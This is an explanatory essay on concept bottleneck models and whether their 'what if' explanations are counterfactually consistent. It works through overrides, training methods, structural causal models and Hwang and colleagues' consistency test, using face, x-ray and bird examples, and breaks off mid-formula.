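# Concept bottleneck models and the counterfactual consistency of their explanations

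## How concept-based predictors work and what "changing a concept" can mean

A concept-based predictor is a machine-learning model that labels an input using features that people can name, called concepts. A model that grades knee x-rays might use "bone spur" and "narrow joint space" as concepts, and a model that labels photographs of faces might use "smiling". The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, or CBM, in which a neural network turns the input into one score per concept and a second, usually much simpler function computes the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name but presents it as the revival of an older idea. Researchers had built face and animal recognisers on named attributes by 2009, but ordinary neural networks then overtook them in accuracy. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann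 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on CBMs, counts 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

CBMs owe much of their appeal to the "what if" questions they let users ask. An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to a label, so it gives a radiologist nothing she can adjust that corresponds to a bone spur. With a CBM, she can look up the score for "bone spur", change it, and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis. Researchers disagree about what such a change means, and the answer a user gets can depend on which interpretation is right.

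### From input to label

A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder, *g*, maps an input *x* to *k* scores, one for each concept. The label head, *f*, maps those scores to a label, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

Suppose a CBM has to tell living rooms from bedrooms, an example adapted from Knab and colleagues. For a photograph of a living room, the concept encoder outputs 0.8 for "indoor", 0.6 for "bright" and, mistakenly, 0.8 for "bed". The label head adds the "indoor" score to half the "bright" score, subtracts twice the "bed" score, and outputs "living room" if the total is above zero and "bedroom" otherwise. The total is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.6 = −0.5, so the model outputs "bedroom". A user can see from the arithmetic that the "bed" score outweighs the other two. If she replaces the "bed" score with 0, the total rises to 1.1 and the output becomes "living room".

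In an override, a person replaces one concept score, leaves the others unchanged, and reruns the label head. A correction is an override that gives the true value of a concept the encoder got wrong, as with the missing bed.

Overrides work cleanly only because the label head receives nothing but the concept scores. Koh and colleagues contrast CBMs with two other designs. In one, the network predicts the concepts and the label separately from the same input, so changing a concept score does not affect the label. In the other, the label head receives both the concept scores and the raw input, so a user cannot change a concept in isolation, because evidence about it still reaches the label head through the input. A CBM removes that second path, but it assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that matters for the label. If the list of concepts is too short, either accuracy suffers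 or the scores of unrelated concepts come to encode the missing information, a problem known as leakage.

Most CBMs in the survey by Knab and colleagues follow the living-room pattern. Their concept scores are continuous, typically between 0 and 1, and their label head is a single linear layer, which is simple enough for a person to check. The encoder is as opaque as any other neural network.

### Three ways to train the two parts

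Each training example needs a label *y* and a list of concept labels *c*. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using these labels.

Independent training fits the encoder and the head separately. The encoder learns to predict the concept labels from the inputs, and the head learns to predict the final label from the true concept labels. But when the trained model is used, the head receives the encoder's scores, which contain errors that were absent from the head's training data.

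Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then freezes it and fits the head on the encoder's scores. The head can then compensate for the encoder's weaknesses, for instance by giving little weight to a concept the encoder detects badly.

Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising the sum

Σᵢ [ label loss( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ concept loss( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Here *i* runs over the training examples and *j* over the concepts, each loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and the positive number λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, which leaves an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose units need not correspond to any concept. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the encoder can shift its version of a concept towards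 whatever helps predict the label. This can improve accuracy, as it did when Koh and colleagues trained models to identify birds, but it also allows leakage.

The training method also affects what value a user must enter to change a concept. When concepts are either present or absent, an independently trained head takes zeros and ones, so "no smile" is 0. Koh and colleagues instead feed the sequential and joint heads the encoder's raw outputs, which are unbounded real numbers. To enter "no smile", a user then needs to know what number the encoder normally produces for an unsmiling face, and Knab and colleagues observe that users often don't know this. Knab and colleagues also find no dominant training method in the literature, although joint and sequential training are both common. Independent training tends to suit overrides best, and its main drawback is that it needs true concept labels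 for both parts.

### Where concept labels come from

In the first CBMs, people supplied the concept labels. Radiologists had assessed ten clinical concepts for the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used. Koh and colleagues also used bird photographs labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. These labels were noisy, so they replaced each one with the majority answer for the species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. This is reasonable for telling species apart, but it means that a label may describe the species better than the bird in the picture, which is awkward for "what if" questions about that particular bird.

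Human annotation is slow and expensive, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, name its cost as the main limit on scaling up the approach. Many newer systems use other models instead. A large language model proposes concepts relevant to the task, and a vision-language model, a network trained to match images with text, scores each concept by how similar its representations of the image and the phrase are. Knab and colleagues point out that choosing and defining the concepts is a separate task from connecting each one to patterns in the data. A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

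*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared machine-made concept labels with expert ones and found the machine labels less accurate. Models trained on them also had more leakage or less cleanly separated concepts, depending on the dataset. Vision-language models have improved since, so the size of the gap may have changed. Still, the finding shows that a score named "smiling" can fail to track smiles very well, even when the phrase that defines the concept is clear.

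### Observing, intervening and asking a counterfactual

Concepts are rarely independent, and changing one may change others. A structural causal model can describe these dependencies. It has one equation per variable, which fixes how that variable depends on its direct causes and on unobserved factors, and a probability distribution over the unobserved factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, a game with two dice. The two rolls are the unobserved factors. A spectator sees only their sum and their difference, which the model's two equations compute.

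A causal graph shows which variables depend on which, without giving the exact equations. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation, and a double-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unobserved factor. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following single-headed arrows forward. In the dice game, the sum and the difference depend on the same two rolls, but neither is a descendant of the other.

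The dice game illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. If the spectator observes that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, and the difference is certainly 0. If somebody instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is still 0 with probability one in six. Reporting a false sum is an intervention because it replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. An intervention can therefore affect other variables only if they are descendants of the changed variable, as *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) also stresses. An observation, however, can change what one should believe about a variable's causes, its effects and anything else that correlates with them.

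A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a past case had one thing been different. Bareinboim and colleagues use an imaginary drug to show how far it can depart from the other two. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients have.

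An intervention that gave everyone the drug would result in 25 per cent of patients surviving, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. The drug nevertheless looks effective in the hospital's records, where 74 per cent of treated patients survived and only 32 per cent of untreated ones did. A counterfactual question is about a particular patient, such as whether a man who went without the drug and died would have lived had he taken it.

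Answering takes three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists under their usual names of abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the unobserved factors from what happened. Most resistant patients got the drug, and most of those who did not get it survived anyway, so an untreated patient who died was resistant with a probability of only about 2 per cent.
2. Make the change. The constant "treated" replaces the equation for treatment.
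3. Predict the outcome from the changed equations, keeping the unobserved factors as inferred. A treated patient lives only if he is resistant, so this one would have lived with a probability of about 2 per cent.

The 25 per cent and the 2 per cent concern the same drug, but the counterfactual also carries over everything one has learned about this patient. An introductory post on the forum LessWrong, *What is a counterfactual?*, explains the added difficulty with games of chance, where one has to know which random elements would have come out the same, such as the player's die roll.

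These calculations were easy because the equations were given, which is seldom the case in practice. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data are not enough to answer interventional questions, and even complete knowledge of the effects of interventions is not enough to answer counterfactual ones. Partial knowledge of the model, such as its causal graph, makes only some of these questions answerable.

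### One face and one question

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, apply these tools to concept-based predictors. Their example, labelling faces as attractive or not, is small enough to work through by hand. They also run experiments on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, including attractiveness.

The example has three binary concepts: gender (0 for male, 1 for female), smile, and high cheekbones. Smiling affects only the cheekbones. The probability of high cheekbones is 0.6 with a smile and 0.3 without one, for both men and women. Gender and smile are correlated because they share an unobserved factor, but neither causes the other. In this imaginary population, 69 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men smile. The shared factor is not a realistic account of where gender comes from, but it gives the example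 a concept that correlates with smiling without being affected by it.

The label head outputs "attractive" if there is a smile, high cheekbones, or both. It also takes gender as an input, but gender does not affect the output. The table gives the probability of each combination of concepts and the resulting label.

| Gender | Smile | High cheekbones | Probability | Output of the label head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
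| male | no | no | 0.168 | not attractive |
| male | no | yes | 0.072 | attractive |
| male | yes | no | 0.096 | attractive |
| male | yes | yes | 0.144 | attractive |
| female | no | no | 0.112 | not attractive |
| female | no | yes | 0.048 | attractive |
| female | yes | no | 0.144 | attractive |
| female | yes | yes | 0.216 | attractive |

In this example, a photograph shows a man who is smiling and has high cheekbones, and the model outputs "attractive". Hwang and colleagues assume that the image determines all three concepts with certainty, which rules out errors by the concept encoder. The probability that the model would still have output "attractive" if the man had not been smiling is written P(Ŷₛ₌₀ = 1 | X = x). Here Ŷ is the model's output, 1 stands for "attractive", the subscript marks the imagined absence of a smile, and X = x means that the image actually observed was *x*.

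Without a smile, the label head's prediction depends only on the man's cheekbones. What the model would have predicted "had he not smiled" therefore depends on what would have happened to his cheekbones, and the phrase can be interpreted in several ways on that point.

Changing a concept can mean editing its score. For example, the user sets "smile" to 0, leaves "male" and "high cheekbones" unchanged, and reruns the label head. This override requires no knowledge of faces and no structural causal model, since it concerns only how the label head responds to its inputs. Koh and colleagues state explicitly that they study this kind of change.

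The question can also be about the man himself. If he had not smiled in front of the same camera, his cheekbones would have looked as they do without a smile, the photograph would have been different, and the model would have processed that photograph instead. Changing the world in this sense is a counterfactual about the whole chain from face to label, and it requires the three steps. Among those who favour this reading, Hwang and colleagues conclude that most concept-based predictors leave such questions open, while others want to build the causal relations between concepts into the predictor itself.

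The change can also be treated as evidence. The model receives as input that the smile is absent and updates its other concept scores according to how concepts occur together in the data, much as the spectator who sees a sum of 2 revises his view of the difference. The cheekbone score may change, as it may when one changes the world. But the gender score may change too, because smiling correlates with gender, even though changing the man's smile could not change his gender.

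Hwang and colleagues add a requirement that is separate from the choice of what "changing a concept" means. Many different models may fit the same training and test data equally well. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every observable combination of input, concepts and prediction the same probability. A class of models is counterfactually consistent for a given counterfactual question if all its observationally equivalent members give the same answer. Hwang and colleagues call such a class "causally interpretable". If a class lacks this property, the data give a user no grounds for preferring one model's answer to a conflicting answer from an equivalent model. A class can have this property for one question but not for another.

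The term has a different meaning in the consistency rule of causal inference. Under that rule, if a variable in fact had a certain value, the outcome under that value is the outcome that occurred. For example, a patient who chose to take a drug would have had the same outcome if he had been made to take it. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues, against Cole, Frangakis and VanderWeele, that the rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals rather than an assumption. Hwang and colleagues use the word for the rule in their proofs and for agreement between models in their introduction. In the face example, the man did smile, so by the rule the output had he smiled is the actual output, "attractive". Two models can both satisfy the rule and match the table exactly, yet differ on what the output would have been had he kept a straight face.

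## First view: changing a concept means editing a number inside the model

Such a disagreement need not matter to a user who is asking only how one particular model responds to its own concept scores. An override supplies a list of scores to the label head, which is a function and so returns one output for each list. Each override therefore has one answer for a given model, and anyone with a copy of the model can check it by rerunning the label head. For the smiling man, the override leads to the table's row for an unsmiling man with high cheekbones, so the answer is "still attractive", with certainty.

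The main attraction of this view is that we can run the label head even when the causes and effects of the concepts are unknown or disputed, as they often are. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which goes along with arthritis but does not cause it, so inducing swelling would not give a patient arthritis. A CBM can still use swelling to predict the grade of arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the prediction. An auditor who wants to know how far the model's output depends on the swelling score can measure that directly.

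One might object that the man's cheekbones could have looked different without the smile. A defender of this view replies that the question was about the label head and not about the man. (The objection has no force anyway if the label head uses no descendant of the changed concept, but here it uses the cheekbones.)

### Correcting mistakes on x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues claim that overrides yield counterfactual explanations. In their example, a model would not have predicted severe arthritis for a patient if it had not scored the joint space as too narrow. The "if" clause is about the score, which fits their statement that they study changes within the model. They add that overrides will not mean much unless the scores match the true concepts.

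Most of Koh and colleagues' evidence comes from corrections. In the x-ray task, which uses 36,369 data points, the model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. Before any correction, the CBMs had a root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of a mistake, of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, about the same as an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert by replacing the model's concept scores with the radiologists' recorded values, in an order they had fixed on separate data. Correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the error to about 0.3 grades.

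The bird task uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The simulated expert corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the relevant part of the bird was visible. Accuracy again improved substantially, but only after the expert had corrected several groups, chosen in random order. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, needed 43 randomly chosen corrections to halve the error on birds, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about.

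Corrections do not always help. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with very little weight on the concept labels, putting in the true concepts slightly increased its error. Replacing the x-ray model's three-layer label head with a linear one also made corrections less effective, though accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain why. So two models with similar accuracy can respond differently to the same edit.

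These experiments also differ from the explanations they are meant to support. A correction moves a score towards the truth, so one can check whether the label improves. A "what if" about the smiling man moves a correct score away from the truth, and there is no photograph of him with a straight face to compare the answer with. The experiments show that overrides can repair predictions, but the claim that overrides also explain predictions rests on the simpler argument that the label head is a function.

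### The number a user has to write in

The argument assumes that "no smile" corresponds to a number, which is not always true. The sequential and joint bird models receive unbounded scores, which a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), would turn into probabilities. No finite score *s* gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Koh and colleagues get around this with percentiles. They mark a concept as absent by entering the 5th percentile of the encoder's scores for that concept across the training data, and as present by entering the 95th. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains why a rule like this is necessary. A CBM defines how to get from a score to a concept value, but not how to get from a concept value back to a score, so the designer has to add that step.

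Suppose a linear label head multiplies the smile score by 0.5, adds 0.8 for everything else about a particular face, and outputs "attractive" if the total is above zero. The 5th percentile of smile scores is −1.5 and the 1st percentile is −2. If we remove the smile by setting its score to the 5th percentile, the total is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05 and the label is still "attractive". If we use the 1st percentile, the total is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the label flips. A user who asks what the label would be without the smile therefore gets an answer that depends on which percentile represents "no smile".

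Koh and colleagues call their rule ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why corrections worked less well on the sequential and joint bird models. They tried feeding probabilities to the label head instead, so that a user could enter 0 or 1 directly. Corrections then worked better, but the joint model's error rate without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

A poorly chosen value can make the model much less accurate. Some researchers enter zero for any concept that is not visible in the picture. If a black tern's wings are out of view, they enter zero for "black wing", which marks the concept as absent even though the bird has black wings. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level.

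### Searching for the edit that flips a label

With an override, the user changes a concept's value and the model returns a label. In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), the user instead names the label she wanted, and the model returns a set of concept values that would produce it.

Their model first encodes the input as a list of internal numbers, from which it predicts the concepts and then the label. A second network takes this list, the predicted concepts, the predicted label and the label the user wants, and generates a new list. The model predicts a second set of concepts from the new list and passes them to the same label head. It is trained to predict the true concepts and label, to get the requested label from the second set of concepts, and to keep the two lists close together so that few concepts change.

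In the knee example, the model finds both a narrow joint space and bone spurs and predicts grade 2. Removing the bone spurs does not change the prediction. When the user asks what would have given grade 1, the model keeps the bone spurs and removes the narrow joint space.

Dominici and colleagues tested the method on images of simple shapes, on sums of handwritten digits and on birds. On average, 98.5 per cent of the concept sets it proposed produced the requested label. Four existing search methods, applied to the concepts of a standard CBM, averaged between 86.9 and 94.3 per cent. The gap was largest on birds, where the weakest existing method reached 66.2 per cent and the new method 99.0 per cent.

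They also built a version of the shapes data in which colour was correlated with the label but not supposed to determine it. In a standard CBM, changing the colour shifted the prediction by 0.17 on average, about as much as changing the shape. Training the generator together with the rest of the model cut the effect of colour to 0.02 and increased the effect of shape. Because the generator favours small changes, the label head learns to depend on a few decisive concepts. This may well be an improvement, but the method produces a different model, so its explanations don't apply to the CBM that would have been trained without it.

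The reversed question can also have several answers, whereas overrides are appealing because they give only one. In the face example, an unsmiling man with low cheekbones would become "attractive" if either concept changed, and the two changes are equally small. Dominici and colleagues allow for this by sampling several proposals. They also suggest that users could act on the proposals, for instance by saving 10 per cent more each month to get a loan. But their main test checks only whether the label head returns the requested label, not what else would change in the life of someone who saved more.

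### Editing a network that has no concept scores

Most deployed networks were not built as CBMs, so they have no "smile" entry to edit. Koh and colleagues doubted that researchers could do much to edit concepts in such networks. Even if a researcher finds a pattern in a network's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) that predicts a concept well, it is still unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept.

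Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), propose a procedure:

1. Train a probe, a small model *q* that predicts the concepts from the activations *z* at one layer. This takes only a modest set of examples with concept labels.
2. Given the concept values *c′* that the user wants, search for new activations *z′* that minimise λ · concept loss( q(z′), c′ ) + distance( z, z′ ). The first term pushes the probe's output towards the wanted concepts, and the second keeps the activations close to where they were.
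3. Feed *z′* through the remaining layers and read off the new label.

They define a model's "intervenability" as the average label loss before such edits minus the average loss after them. If the edits put in true concept values, a positive number means the model uses those values to improve its label predictions on average. They can also retrain the later layers to increase intervenability, leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged.

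The results in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* vary with the data. On photographs of animals with 85 attributes, edits improved the predictions of ordinary networks without retraining, and retrained networks did better than CBMs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs for which a language model supplied the concepts, retraining again made edits more effective. On chest x-rays, edits helped only after retraining, and the retrained networks then did better than the CBM. Even before edits, the retrained networks were somewhat better than the CBM, scoring 0.808 against 0.765 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

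The chest x-ray result illustrates how an edit can reveal something that a probe's accuracy cannot. A probe may find a concept in a network's activations even if the later layers make little use of it, and Laguna and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in the x-ray case. But the edit is less clear-cut than changing one entry in a list, because many different activations can satisfy the same probe and the procedure picks one by a chosen measure of distance. On the animal photographs, a nonlinear probe led to larger improvements than a linear one. The answer therefore depends on the network, the probe and the search settings.

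### Training the named concepts to drive the output

Overriding a score shows how much it matters, but one can also train a model so that the right scores matter. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CCW-Net. It freezes an existing network and adds a concept encoder and a new label head on top. Each concept gets a vector instead of a single score. The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how the concept appears in this case. A vector of length zero adds nothing of its own to the output.

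Three additional training terms shape the effect of each concept:

- **Necessity:** replacing an absent concept's vector with one typical of its presence should leave the output unchanged.
- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the concepts that are present, added to the output for an empty list, should reproduce the correct output.
- **Independence:** the separate contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

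Rountree and colleagues make claims only about how the concept vector affects the model's output, and leave effects in the world to future work. Their main measure is the share of the total effect that comes from concepts labelled as present. They used a flight simulator with four concepts (two kinds of pursuit, plus climbing and diving), two of which are present at any time. CCW-Net reached 94.5 per cent. An earlier system of similar design reached 50.0 per cent, as would be expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four concepts. It still predicted the concepts with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

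Much of the gain comes from the architecture. Without the extra training terms, CCW-Net still scored 88.1 per cent on the flight task. On a driving task it scored 89.8 per cent with the terms and 87.5 without. The comparison on birds, 91.3 per cent against 41.6 for a standard CBM, does not test the terms because neither model was trained with them. The terms mattered far more when Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the flight task. The placebo accounted for 98 per cent of the effect without the terms and still accounted for 28 per cent with them. Accuracy on the real concepts was above 95 per cent in both cases, so a user looking only at the concept predictions would not have noticed the placebo's influence.

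However, the training terms are a poor fit for some "what if" questions. Necessity penalises any change in the output when somebody switches on an absent concept. If a model met that requirement perfectly, the answer to "what if this patient had a bone spur?" would always be "the same grade". The penalty is only one term among several, so it discourages such changes without ruling them out. Independence also excludes some ordinary rules. In the face example, a smile or high cheekbones alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but both together also raise it only to 1, rather than to 2, the sum of their separate contributions. CCW-Net makes the effects of concepts easier to state partly by steering the model away from label heads like this one.

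### Combinations the data never contained

So far this section has considered what a single model returns. Hwang and colleagues also want models that fit the data equally well to agree. Overrides can fail this test, and showing this requires no assumptions about how faces work.

In a simpler hypothetical population, everyone who smiles has high cheekbones and nobody else does. One label head outputs "attractive" when the person smiles, regardless of cheekbones, and another outputs it when the person has high cheekbones, regardless of smiling.

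| Smile | High cheekbones | Occurs in the data | Head that uses the smile | Head that uses the cheekbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | attractive | attractive |
| no | no | yes | not attractive | not attractive |
| no | yes | no | not attractive | attractive |
| yes | no | no | attractive | not attractive |

With the same encoder, the two models are observationally equivalent, meaning they agree on every face in the data and would agree on any further faces from this population. But if a user sets "smile" to 0 for a smiling face, one head outputs "not attractive" and the other outputs "attractive".

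The trouble comes from the empty rows, which are combinations that never occur in the data. In the original face example every combination occurs, and unsmiling men with high cheekbones make up 7.2 per cent of the population. Any label head that fits that population must output "attractive" for them, so all equivalent models agree about the smiling man too. More generally, when concepts are yes-or-no and the encoder makes no errors, equivalent CBMs must agree on an override if the resulting combination has a positive probability in the data. If the probability is zero, any output is consistent with the data. The distinction is less sharp for continuous scores, because exact lists of scores rarely repeat and agreement depends on whether the data contain similar ones.

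With real concept lists, most possible combinations of concepts never appear in training. Koh and colleagues give every image of a species the same attribute labels, so an independently trained label head is trained on at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes, out of a possible 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³. Changing one attribute produces another combination from training only if some other species differs in exactly that attribute.

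Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that even a true correction can cause this problem if the user leaves related concepts wrong. They trained bird models on sets of 50 attributes and corrected these one at a time, in 512 random orders. The models had learned to perform well once all 50 were correct, but in 91.2 per cent of the sequences the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for each correction that made things worse reduced this to 51.4 per cent, and accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. Most of the increases in loss were small. These models also give the label head information beyond the named concepts, and corrections don't change that information, so unfamiliar combinations of concepts are probably only part of the cause.

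A defender of the first view can accept all this and reply that the two heads in the table are different functions, and that the override reveals the difference. An engineer choosing between them could not learn from test accuracy that one depends on smiles and the other on cheekbones. I think this reply succeeds for someone auditing a particular model. It does not help someone who treats the answer as a finding about the data, since retraining on the same photographs could produce the other head and the opposite answer.

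Designers can also try to settle during training how the label should respond to an edited concept. *TRACE* (2026), a CBM that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values during training and penalises differences between the labels predicted with and without the replacements. In its experiments, this step contributed more to performance than any other single component. Another option is to restrict the form of the label head. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) used tasks where the true rule from concepts to label was known, and added noise to the inputs. Label heads of the same form as the true rule recovered their accuracy once the concepts were corrected. Both methods cover combinations of concepts missing from the original data, the first with partly corrected examples and the second with an assumption about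 the rule. Neither can determine the right label for a face with high cheekbones and no smile if no such face exists and nobody knows the rule.

Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) study language models' explanations of their own answers, and judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They draw those inputs from real datasets, partly because artificial edits to patient records had produced medically inconsistent patients. By this standard, the difference between the two heads matters only when a new photograph doesn't resemble the old ones, such as one of a person with high cheekbones and a straight face. In that case, the override will have correctly predicted what each model outputs.

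## Second view: the question is about the world, and most concept-based predictors leave it open

On the second view, "what if he had not smiled?" is a question about the man in the photograph, whose cheekbones might have been low without the smile. Overriding the smile concept doesn't account for that possibility, because it leaves the value for high cheekbones unchanged.

Hwang and colleagues state this question formally and determine which predictors can be used to answer it. Black boxes cannot be used to answer any question of this kind, and a predictor that uses all its concepts can be used to answer only some of them when one concept affects another, as smiling affects the cheekbones.

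### From the face to the prediction

Hwang and colleagues start with a structural causal model of the concepts and add one equation for the image and one for the prediction. They call the result an augmented structural causal model. It has three stages:

1. Each concept gets its value from its own equation, which may refer to other concepts and to unobserved factors.
2. The image depends on all the concepts and on further unobserved factors, such as the lighting. Some of these may be the same factors that affect the concepts.
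3. The prediction depends on the image, on the concepts, or on some selection from them.

A black box computes the label from the image. A concept-based predictor, as Hwang and colleagues use the term, computes it from all the concepts, and a "generalized" one computes it from a chosen set of concepts, T. An intervention on the smile can now affect the cheekbones, the image and the prediction.

A class of predictors contains all models with the same causal graph and the same inputs to the prediction, whatever their equations. For a question about changing a set of concepts W, the answer is Q(W) = P(Ŷ_W | X). In symbols, the class is counterfactually consistent for that question if, for any two members M₁ and M₂,

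P₁(V, X, Ŷ) = P₂(V, X, Ŷ) implies Q₁(W) = Q₂(W)

where V stands for the concepts. A "model" in this definition includes an account of how faces come about as well as a predictor. Two models can therefore contain the very same trained network and still differ, because they make different assumptions about faces.

### Why a black box always leaves the question open

Suppose that people in a set of photographs smile exactly when a clown is standing behind the camera, and that the clown is always reflected in their eyes. One network outputs "attractive" when it detects a smile, and another when it detects the reflection, so they agree on every photograph. Now suppose we intervene to remove one man's smile. The clown is still there, and still reflected in his eyes, because intervening on a variable does not affect its causes. The first network would have output "not attractive" and the second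 "attractive", both with certainty.

The clown is only an illustration. In Hwang and colleagues' example, the image contains a trace of the unobserved factor that determines whether a person smiles, and one of the two black boxes uses that trace. They then prove that black boxes are never counterfactually consistent, regardless of the causal graph of the concepts or which concepts the user wants to change. This is because the image is a descendant of every concept, and the data do not determine how a particular image would have looked after a change. For the same reason, the result covers hybrid designs, in which the label head receives both the image and the concepts.

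### Two accounts of the same cheekbones

Hwang and colleagues show that a concept-based predictor still has the problem, even though its label head does not take the reflection as input. They use two models with the same causal graph and the label head described earlier, which outputs "attractive" for a smile, high cheekbones or both. In each model, two unobserved yes-or-no factors, A and B, affect the cheekbones and are independent of each other and of everything else.

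In the first model, A determines whether a person has high cheekbones when smiling, and B determines it when the person is not smiling. A is present with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. In the second model, a person has high cheekbones if A is present and the person either smiles or has B. Here A is present with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5.

Both models give smiling people high cheekbones with probability 0.6. For unsmiling people, the first model gives 0.3 directly and the second gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Both therefore match every row of the table of faces, and no number of further photographs, one per person, could tell them apart. For the smiling man with high cheekbones, the three steps go as follows:

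1. **Abduction:** he is smiling and has high cheekbones, so A must be present in both models. His face provides no evidence about B, which makes no difference to the cheekbones of someone who is smiling and has A.
2. **Action:** "no smile" replaces the equation for the smile.
3. **Prediction:** he now has high cheekbones only if B is present. The probability of that is 0.3 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

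Without a smile, the label head outputs "attractive" only for high cheekbones, so the probability of "still attractive" is also 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in the other. (A May 2025 draft of the paper gives the first figure as 0.2, but its equations yield 0.3.)

The models differ only in how cheekbones respond to smiling. Sorting people by that response makes the difference visible:

| Cheekbones | High with a smile | High without a smile | Share in the first model | Share in the second model |
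|---|---|---|---|---|
| always high | yes | yes | 18% | 30% |
| raised by smiling | yes | no | 42% | 30% |
| lowered by smiling | no | yes | 12% | 0% |
| always low | no | no | 28% | 40% |

The smiling man belongs to one of the first two groups, which make up 60 per cent of people in both models. Without the smile, his cheekbones would have stayed high only if he is in the first group. The chance of that is 18 in 60 in the first model and 30 in 60 in the second. We cannot tell which group he is in from one photograph, because it shows him only while he is smiling.

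Someone with a copy of this predictor knows exactly what it would output for either face, but not which face the man would have had. In their slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Hwang and colleagues claim that existing models cannot "answer their own counterfactual questions", which makes this missing fact about the man sound like a defect in the network.

### Which concepts the label head may use

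Hwang and colleagues prove a simple test for whether a class of predictors is consistent. For a question about changing the concepts W, the class is consistent if and only if the label head uses only concepts that are in W or are not descendants of anything in W. In symbols, T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W), where T is the set of concepts the label head uses and ND(W) is the set of non-descendants of W. If the question is about the smile, the label head may use smile and gender but not cheekbones.

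The proof splits the answer into three factors. Let Z be the concepts that the label head uses but the question does not change, let v be the concepts' actual values, and let w′ be the new values of the changed concepts. Then

P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σ P(Ŷ | z, w′) · P(Z_w′ = z | v, x) · P(v | x)

where the sum runs over all values of v and z. The last factor is the probability of the actual concept values given the image, and the first is the label head's output for a given set of inputs. The data determine both. The middle factor is the probability that the head's other inputs would have taken the values z after the change, given what they actually were.

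If none of those inputs is a descendant of a changed concept, they would all have kept their actual values, and the middle factor is 1 for those values and 0 for any others. If one of them is a descendant, the data may not determine the middle factor, as with the cheekbones. Hwang and colleagues use a 2021 theorem by Correa, Lee and Bareinboim to show that this happens in general.

The "only if" half of the test means that some equivalent models disagree, but not necessarily for every dataset. In the simpler population, where everyone who smiles has high cheekbones and nobody else does, overrides gave conflicting answers because one label head relied on the smile and the other on the cheekbones. If smiling is what raises the cheekbones, and the two share no hidden cause, then a smiling person would certainly have had low cheekbones without the smile. Both heads output "not attractive" for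 someone with no smile and low cheekbones, so they agree about what would have happened without the smile. In the original population, all equivalent models agree about the override but disagree about what would have happened to the man.

### When an override answers the question about the world

Hwang and colleagues consider a label head that uses only smile and gender, and outputs "attractive" for anyone who smiles or is a woman. They place it in two models with quite different equations. In one, the unobserved factor behind the smile also affects gender, and in the other, the unobserved factor behind gender also affects the smile. In both, removing the man's smile leaves his gender unchanged, so the output would have been "not attractive" with certainty. His cheekbones might have changed, but this label head does not use them. According to the test, every equivalent model gives the same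 answer.

For label heads that pass, Hwang and colleagues also derive a formula that uses only observable quantities:

P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | w′ ∩ T, t \ W) · P(t | x)

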